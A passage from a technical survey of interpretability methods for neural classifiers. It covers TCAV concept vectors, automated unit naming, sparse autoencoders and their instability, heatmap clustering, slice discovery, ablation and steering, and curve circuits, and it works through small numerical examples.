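$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations, $h_k$ computes the score for label $k$ from them, and $X_k$ is the set of inputs with that label. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how much the score changes when each unit's activation rises slightly. A layer with two units and four zebra photographs is enough for an example:

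| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.52 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 | −0.76 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Along the first vector, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph B counts as much as A, although its sensitivity is only a tenth as large. The analyst might get the second vector by using a different set of random photographs. It differs from the first by about 21 degrees, enough to change the sign of B's sensitivity and lower the score to 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect.

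Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim's team therefore trained each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and discarded the concept if its scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" had scored highly for "zebra", but it failed this test. The concepts that passed in two such classifiers included "striped" for zebras, "red" for fire engines, "arms" for dumbbells and "female" for aprons, none of which was a label. The team needed only 30 photographs per concept for the arms result.

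TCAV also helped one doctor identify a specific disagreement with a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1, although it is more typical of level 2. The classifier often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the classifier to give these aneurysms less importance at level 1.

### How the examples shape the vector

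Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, calculated that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples give a tenth of the variance. Their experiments on images, tables and text matched this result, including one on a classifier of film reviews with positive and negative adjectives as concepts.

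Using more examples does not always make the TCAV score more stable. If an input's sensitivity is zero along the vector that the estimates converge on, even a tiny error in the estimate makes the sensitivity positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed number of random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. A single run with as many examples as possible is better for anyone who needs the vector itself, for example to change the network's behaviour. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend a simpler vector, the mean activation of the concept's examples minus that of the random ones, which was the most stable for a given amount of computing.

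Averaging removes random variation but cannot correct a bias in the examples. If most of the photographs for "snow" also contain dogs, the vector will point partly towards dogs every time. A high TCAV score for "husky" would then be little evidence that the classifier uses snow to recognize huskies. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and suggest detecting it by comparing the vectors of related concepts. A simple check would be whether photographs of dogs without snow also score highly along the "snow" vector. Nicolson and colleagues examined a published use of TCAV on skin cancer and found that entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable.

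A vector's meaning also depends on the counterexamples used to find it. A vector that separates stripes from random photographs represents stripes as opposed to anything else, while one that separates stripes from dots and meshes represents stripes as opposed to other textures. Kim's team deliberately used this to compare related concepts. In the skin cancer case, however, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of counterexamples substantially changed what a vector meant.

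They also report that vectors for the same concept in different layers affect the network differently, so a result from one layer may not hold for the whole network. A vector can also depend on where the concept appears, for example by representing stripes on the left of the image. They recommend testing several layers and plotting where in the image a vector responds. An analyst can also make use of the dependence on position by building one vector for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right, then checking whether the classifier treats them alike.

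Räz sees the freedom to choose examples as the main advantage of TCAV, since users can in principle keep adding them until the concept "plane" excludes other shiny, tube-shaped objects. In practice, users have a limited number of images, and TCAV can find only concepts that a flat boundary can separate from other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar address the second limit by replacing TCAV's concept vector with a region whose boundary can curve.

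### Whether the network uses the concept

Freiesleben also requires that the prediction depend on the concept, which a clean separation does not show. TCAV tests for this dependence by measuring how the class score responds to small changes in the activations along the concept vector. However, the vector that best separates examples of the concept from other examples may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

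Suppose stripes raise only the first of two units, while brightness raises both equally. The best separator subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the effect of brightness, so the concept vector points along (1, −1). Suppose also that the "zebra" score ignores the first unit and falls when the second rises. Moving along (1, −1) then raises the score for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, even though adding stripes to a photograph would not change its "zebra" score.

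Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the term "distractors" for signals like the brightness in this example. Their alternative, the pattern-based vector, follows how the activations change as the concept becomes stronger. In the example it points along (1, 0), and the "zebra" score does not change in that direction. It is less clear how often the difference matters, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that vectors computed in different ways were mostly very similar.

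*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage to a single class. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common labels, getting every example of one label wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A better test would remove the unit and measure accuracy on the labels that should depend on it.

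### Names written by models

A model can also write a description of a unit instead of choosing one from a list. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, learned to do this from captions that people wrote for the images that most strongly activated each unit. Bills and colleagues gave a language model text that activated a unit in another language model and asked the first model to explain the unit. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the scores of these explanations fell sharply as the models being explained got larger.

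A description based on a fixed set of images is only a hypothesis. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system for testing such hypotheses. In MAIA, the vision-language model GPT-4V writes short programs that fetch the 15 images with the highest activations, generate new images or edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response. If a unit seems to detect bow ties, MAIA can test images of a pet and a child wearing one. On artificial units built to detect known concepts, people preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to those of human experts in 53%.

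The most practical evidence comes from a classifier of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed tended to appear against its own type of background, but the test images had different pairings. The original classifier labelled 73% of the test images correctly. MAIA examined 50 informative units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new final layer that used only those 22 reached 84%, while one that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method reached 76%. MAIA's judgements therefore captured information about the background shortcut that the standard method missed.

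MAIA still needs supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it shows confirmation bias and draws conclusions from too few images. They reduce the bias by having a fresh copy of the model describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests every name it proposes for a unit. It first sets aside units without a distinctive response, because some units may have no clear function. For each remaining unit, it clusters the 20 images that activate it most strongly, uses CLIP to name each cluster, generates new images from each name, and measures how reliably these activate the unit. One unit had two plausible names, "small round beards", with an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98, so only the second was supported.

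On one network, the method's names had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead probably arises because the method uses the same measure to reject names. The test also doesn't check whether a unit responds to things its name doesn't describe, so the name "curly dense coat" would pass for a unit that responded to every dog, including smooth-haired ones.

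### What the strongest images leave out

Most naming methods rely mainly on the inputs that activate a unit most, such as the top 15 images in a collection of 50,000, which are 0.03% of the total. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead tested names against the whole range of activations. Paid raters marked which images contained the named concept, and the researchers calculated the correlation between those marks and the unit's activations. Correlation passes the sanity checks proposed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

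The best method was Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal, and fits the weights to weak activations as well as strong ones. Even when limited to one concept per unit, it had an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect had 0.16, and MAIA, using a newer language model than the original version did, had 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think descriptions by language models did poorly because they were too specific to the images that activated a unit most strongly and varied more in quality.

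All of these correlations are low. At a correlation of 0.19, a description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation, although mistakes by the raters probably reduced the figure. Part of the problem is giving each unit a single name. In an automatic version of the test on one network, allowing about four concepts per unit instead of one raised the correlation for a version of Linear Explanations from 0.18 to 0.29, but the longer descriptions are harder for people to use.

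Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the strongest images may be a better guide to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which tend to have a single meaning. This holds only for some data. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model name latents and then use each name to predict which new images would activate the latent. Guessing would score 50%. On computer-generated faces, names based on strong activations did best. On tissue slides, names based on the very strongest images scored 64%, while those based on images drawn from above the 40th percentile of activation scored 70%. One latent for pale staining may respond most to empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. Showing the model more images improved the names on every dataset, and so did including random images that did not activate the latent.

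By 2026, Network Dissection served mainly as a baseline, and researchers were increasingly naming latents instead of units. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model writes one sentence about each feature and then tests it on new inputs, but it bases the sentence on at most five of the strongest inputs. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that refines and tests explanations of a language model's latents. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to name an image model's latents, and the agent's prompt lets it skip experiments if the strongest images already seem decisive. The prompt also includes a warning that the dogs, cats and grass in its worked examples are not evidence about the latent, presumably to keep them out of the names.

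## Finding features and subgroups without naming them first

Researchers can look for features and subgroups first and name them after seeing the results, rather than start from a list of names. Some methods search for recurring directions in a classifier's activations. Others group inputs using either the classifier's mistakes or explanations of its predictions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

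A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of another network, which stays unchanged. Its encoder turns the activations at one layer into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version:

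$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $f$ is the sparse code and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. A latent is one entry of the dictionary along with its strength on a given input, which is one of the numbers in $f$. Stevens and colleagues studied layers with 768 units and used a dictionary of 24,576 entries. Training minimises

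$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which favours codes with few active latents. Without the penalty, such a large dictionary could copy the units one by one.

Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the wheel, snout and feather directions from the superposition example, and the encoder takes the reading along each and applies ReLU. A wheel alone gives activations of (1, 0) and a code of (1, 0, 0), which reconstructs the activations exactly. A wheel and a snout together give activations of (0.5, 0.87) and a code of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The code identifies both features, but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be.

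The penalty weakens the code further. For the wheel alone, a strength of $f$ gives a loss of $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best strength is 0.9 instead of 1. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues introduced it to SAEs for language models, where it gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents and left fewer dead latents, which never activate.

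SAEs continue an older line of work. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats several methods as ways to approximate a table of activations $A$ by a product $ZD$, where $D$ is the dictionary and each row of $Z$ is the code for one row of $A$. ACE, from 2019, uses K-means clustering, which assigns each activation one dictionary entry. CRAFT, from 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an activation combine several entries but allows no negative numbers in $Z$ or $D$. An SAE trains a network to compute $Z$ and limits how many entries are active. It can learn from small batches of data, which makes it practical for hundreds of millions of activations.

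This training doesn't name the latents. Analysts usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, though inputs that activate it weakly might suggest a different name. In Stevens and colleagues' interface, a user marks part of a picture, such as a blue jay's wing. The program adds up the codes for the marked patches, picks the strongest latents, and shows other images that activate them strongly. For the wing, these images showed blue feathers.

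### What SAEs find in image models

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP, which learned from images with captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Neither is a classifier, but people build classifiers on top of both. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 latent closest to the Brazil latent also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. For crashes, DINOv2 had only latents for visual details such as crumpled metal. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with captions leads a network to group things that look different but are related in meaning.

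That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few latents they found by manual inspection. Failing to find a latent in one dictionary is also weak evidence that the network lacks the feature, since a second SAE might contain it. With a different kind of SAE, Fel and colleagues found a DINOv2 latent that responds to barbers but not to their clients, so it seems to represent more than a visual detail. Another responds to the shadows of dogs, a category few people would have thought to list.

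*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one SAE on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one code of 6,144 latents. At each training step, the code computed from one randomly chosen model has to rebuild the activations of all three, which favours latents for features the models have in common.

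More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in the three models. They could have been active on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a latent's activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others. The average was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the transformer. For the hundred or so latents that contributed most to reconstruction, it was between 50% and 80%. The researchers infer that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared. However, a latent that is active more often tends to contribute more to reconstruction and has more chances to coincide, which may explain part of this link. Some latents were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted views.

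Only 23% to 38% of the shared latents had a reasonably close match in an SAE trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. The joint objective could also have created some of the unmatched latents, and even two SAEs trained on the same model would not match completely.

### Latents in text classifiers

Most of what a language model represents is irrelevant to a label such as "offensive", so interpreting a text classifier requires finding fewer features. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, an SAE designed for this setting. It reads the activations at a single position in the text, where the model has gathered the information used to predict the label. A small group of latents also feeds a simple classifier that learns to reproduce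 the model's predicted labels, which encourages the SAE to put the relevant features in that group. A penalty discourages any latent from activating on more than 10% of the sentences.

They tested it on seven language models of different sizes and four tasks: classifying news by topic, film reviews by sentiment, tweets by sentiment, and tweets by offensiveness. They had each method find 20 concepts. The table shows each method's results averaged over the seven models.

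| Method | Labels unchanged when only the concepts remain | Labels changed by removing one active concept | Similarity of the sentences that activate a concept | Sentences that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 95% | 3% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99% | 21% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 95% | 7% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 97% | 13% | 0.41 | 9% |

The similarity scores come from a separate language model and are relative to the typical similarity within each dataset. ClassifSAE scored highest on six of the seven models, and ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher on the largest. HI-Concept had the most influence on the labels, as expected, since its training rewards something close to that measure, but its concepts were harder to interpret. A typical sentence activates about ten of them, compared with about two of ClassifSAE's. A person can check two concepts much more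 easily than ten, but removing either of the two would usually leave the label the same.

Some of the concepts subdivide the labels. In a classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology, ClassifSAE found one concept for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam. Such concepts could help show which kinds of article the classifier mislabels. But Le Bail and colleagues trained the dictionary to predict the labels, so its concepts may reflect the added classifier as well as the language model.

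### Latents that change from run to run

If latents were the network's own categories, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. To check this, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries in the way that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

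$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are unit-length entries in the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ pairs entries across them. Identical dictionaries score 1. The table shows results on DINOv2 and the share of the variation in the activations that each method reconstructs. The two NMF methods are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation.

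| Method | Variation rebuilt | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts return in a second run and the rest are new. But stability is an average, so it would also be about 0.5 if every concept had changed moderately.

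In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. In this model, latents do tend to be either reliable or unreliable, with fewer in between. More training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it.

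The stable latents carried most of the information. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of stable and unstable latents separately, using four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their activating less often. Switching off the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments.

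The team also repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there, but automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. A plausible explanation therefore does not prove that a latent reflects something the network learned, so stability is a useful second check.

Individual unstable latents rarely returned, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. The triangle of wheel, snout and feather directions shows how this can happen. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two of the three directions, with no negative weights. Rotating the triangle by 60 degrees gives three new directions that cover the plane in the same way, but none has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one, so the 0.7 rule would count all three latents as new. Gerasimov and colleagues found similar behaviour in an artificial dataset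 with 20 features in one plane and 80 outside it. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

If someone challenges a classification by pointing to an unstable latent, another analyst could train an equally good SAE that does not contain it. The challenge would be stronger if it rested on a latent that appears in many runs, or on the region that a group of latents covers.

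### Making dictionaries more stable

The strict form of the archetypal SAE requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights, so no entry can point in a direction far from the data. Because averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed form lets each entry move a small distance from the average. On DINOv2, the relaxed form was as stable as the older factorisation methods and reconstructed the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

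They also compared dictionaries with the last-layer weights of trained classifiers, which are directions the classifiers are known to use. For each label, they took the cosine between its weights and the best-matching dictionary entry, then averaged over labels. With the largest dictionaries, the average on ResNet-50 was 0.31 for a TopK SAE and 0.62 for the relaxed form. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, it was 0.17 and 0.56. This is better evidence than stability alone, because a restriction can make every run produce the same wrong answer. Convex NMF is just as stable, but it misses almost half of the variation. However, the last-layer weights are directions for labels, so a good match is only weak evidence that the dictionary finds features that have no label.

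Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy, adding a penalty on large weights to the SAE's loss. In a small language model, the share of live latents that matched across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, by a stricter standard than Gerasimov and colleagues used. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE of that size might do as well, but they leave that comparison to future work.

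### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a good SAE does not fully reconstruct the activations. The TopK SAE on DINOv2 leaves out about a tenth of the variation. When Stevens and colleagues edit a latent, they add this remainder back so that the edit does not also delete it, but the remainder stays unexplained. In the text classifiers, using only ClassifSAE's concepts changed about 3% of the labels. For those sentences, the active concepts cannot explain the classifier's original label.

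SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Missing a feature that occurs in one input in 10,000 adds very little to the average error, so training only weakly favors using a latent for it. If a classifier treats a small group of people differently because of such a feature, an SAE could reconstruct the activations very well overall and still miss that feature.

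The training objective can also favour latents that combine features. In the triangle example, a fourth dictionary entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would let one active latent, instead of two, reconstruct a wheel and a snout that appear together. If they often did, adding this entry would lower the loss, even though the network stores the two features separately. An analyst looking at this latent's top images might conclude that the network has a category for dogs in cars.

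Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores differ much between a learned dictionary and a largely random one. In one type of SAE for language models, they kept each dictionary entry within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction. This SAE reconstructed almost as much of the model's activations as a fully trained one. Across their tests, such restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about equally well when the researchers used latents to edit the model. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an entry can stay that close to its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. Even so, high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

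### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

A more basic objection is that the model may represent some concepts as loops or curves rather than as single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures and years lie along curves. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one day to the next, the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

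Suppose an image classifier represents the direction a dog's head faces as a point on a circle. An SAE dictionary with three entries 120 degrees apart could describe every position, usually with two entries active at once. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole shape. Alternatively, the dictionary could have twelve entries spaced 30 degrees apart, with only the nearest one active, which they call shattering. No head would be more than 15 degrees from an entry, so the error would never exceed about 7% of the squared length ($\sin^2 15^\circ$). An analyst who looked at these latents one by one would report twelve categories of dog head, although the network represents a single, smoothly varying quantity.

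In Llama, they found a mixture they call dilution, with many partly redundant latents covering overlapping stretches of each curve. All five types of SAE they tried needed more latents than the shape has dimensions. Goodfire's summary of the same research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Both names are accurate, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to one scale.

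The objection also helps explain why latents change between runs, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. As a partial solution, Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether they tend to activate together or exclude one another. This recovered the known shapes for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. Their evidence comes from a language model and from sentences written to vary one concept at a time. Size, colour and pose also vary continuously in photographs, so image classifiers could well have the same problem, but this would need to be tested separately.

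### Grouping predictions by their explanations

SAEs find directions, but some methods look directly for the sets of inputs that make up a learned category. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups inputs by their heatmaps so that an analyst can find a classifier's typical and unusual strategies without inspecting thousands of heatmaps one at a time. The analyst computes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, clusters them, and looks for clusters that suggest an unexpected strategy.

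The clustering starts from a table $W$ of similarities between heatmaps. Suppose that, of the heatmaps for six photographs of huskies, three are bright on the dog and three on the snow. The similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is now a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others. In this example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, so the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. Real heatmaps don't separate this cleanly, so analysts look for the largest jump among the small eigenvalues.

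A cluster of heatmaps highlighting snow would be a good reason to suspect a shortcut, even if the classifier labelled all of those photographs correctly. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets by ranking labels by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into clusters, so analysts know where to look first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a single heatmap cannot support a conclusion about the classifier's general behaviour.

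SpRAy inherits the weaknesses of heatmaps. It could group the three faces whose heatmaps highlighted the eyes for different reasons, because those heatmaps look alike. It could also split one strategy into two clusters if snow appears at the top of one picture and at the bottom of another. The method works best when a shortcut always appears in the same place, such as a caption in the corner of an image.

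### Subgroups where a classifier fails

Slice discovery looks for subsets of the data, called slices, that people can describe and on which the classifier does worse than usual. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) tested two leading methods, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both represent each image as a vector and cluster the vectors, taking the classifier's errors into account. If a class combines airplanes and dogs, these methods may not separate the two unless the classifier makes more mistakes on one than on the other.

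Fifteen computer science students looked at slices, or groups, of photographs in which a network had to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. For each slice, they saw 20 images and described the group on which they thought the network did badly. As a baseline, some slices were random samples of the network's mistakes. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the accuracy for that object in general.

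The descriptions that could be checked were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline of random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. Three people saw each slice. All three agreed that one slice showed broccoli on pizza, but for 75% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, they did not all describe the same group.

A slice can look convincing and still mislead. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods select mistakes from within a group. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of huskies, both in general and in 200 photographs taken indoors. It still makes 60 mistakes indoors, more than enough to fill a slice of 20. That slice would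 show only misclassified indoor huskies, even though the classifier is no less accurate on huskies indoors.

A method could also score well on an automatic benchmark by finding groups that are not failures. The widely used test collection *dcbench* includes slices on which a classifier is supposed to do badly, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that the classifiers do better than average on some of them.

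A more recent method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), works with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. It attaches keywords to each slice. On standard datasets with known biases, it usually beat earlier methods. In one case, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belonged to the right group was up to about 65 percentage points higher. It builds slices only from misclassified images, which its designers believe makes failures easier to isolate. But a user can't tell from those images alone how often the classifier succeeds on the same kind of input, and so could still draw the wrong conclusion from the indoor huskies.

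Johnson and colleagues recommend testing every description on new images before acting on it, and suggest that future tools show users examples that contradict their guess. For the indoor huskies, those examples would be the 140 photographs that the classifier got right.

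## Intervening on features and circuits

A classifier can have a latent for snow that no later layer uses, so finding that latent does not show that the classifier relies on snow to recognise huskies. To test this, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the label changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero or its average over many images. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Steering shifts activations along the direction that represents a feature, either towards the feature or away from it.

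The measured effect of a unit depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a unit adds half its activation to the "husky" score. Its activation is 3 on a photograph of a husky, 2 on the average image and 1.8 on a copy of the photograph with the dog painted out. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 1.5, setting it to the average lowers it by 0.5, and patching in the value from the copy lowers it by 0.6. Only the last figure measures what the dog in this photograph adds to the score through the unit. If the unit is rarely at zero on real images, zeroing it also gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

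If removing a set of components lowers the network's score sharply, the network may just be sensitive to damage of any kind, so researchers also remove the same number of random components for comparison. If the score doesn't fall, another component may compute the same thing as the one removed. For example, if two units detect snow identically and a later unit takes the larger of their outputs, removing either one changes nothing, and researchers have to remove both to see that the network uses snow.

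### Editing one latent

Sparse autoencoders offer a convenient way to choose what to change. Stevens and colleagues encode a layer's activations, change one number in the code, decode the result and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then compare the network's outputs before and after. If the strength of latent $i$ changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, nearly everything cancels:

$$x' = (x-\hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

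Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, so the edit is a form of steering, and errors in the rest of the reconstruction don't affect it. Concept bottleneck models also let users edit concepts, but they must be built for that purpose, whereas this method works on existing networks.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP labelled a photograph "blue jay". When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the latent for blue feathers, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another, DINOv2 was labelling each patch of a picture. When they suppressed a "sand" latent throughout the picture, the labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels hardly changed.

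Both results are what we would expect from the latents' names, and a wrong name could easily have led to a wrong prediction. However, Stevens and colleagues found these examples by exploring manually, so it is unclear how often such edits fail. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the latent is one of the network's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues found that largely random dictionaries did about as well in editing tests.

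Editing one feature can change the readings of others if their directions overlap. In the triangle of wheel, snout and feather directions, a wheel and a snout together give activations of (0.5, 0.87) and a wheel reading of 0.5. Subtracting the snout direction leaves (1, 0), which doubles the wheel reading to 1. If the label then changed from "dog" to "car", the cause could be the missing snout, the higher wheel reading or both.

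### Circuits read from the weights

Editing a latent shows that later layers use it, but not how earlier layers compute it. Olah and colleagues began the study of circuits by reading such computations from the weights of InceptionV1. One of their clearest examples is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each detector responds to curves with a particular orientation and a radius of about 60 pixels, and gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors.

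A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a full one. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. In effect, the full detector checks each point along an arc for a short piece of curve running in the right direction.

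Suppose the arc passes through five positions in the grid. At each position, the full detector gives a weight of 1 to the simple detector with the matching orientation and −1 to the one with the opposite orientation. It also adds a constant of −2 to the total. A matching arc activates the positively weighted detector at all five positions, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. A line that touches the arc at one point gives 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. An arc that bends the other way also gives 0.

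Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. On synthetic curves, the artificial units responded much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations, although they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The account is therefore enough to reproduce the main behaviour, but it does not establish what the many smaller weights in the original network do.

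Olah and colleagues also traced the mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads through the weights. For example, units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side. The researchers deferred testing this account by editing the weights, so it has less support than the account of curves.

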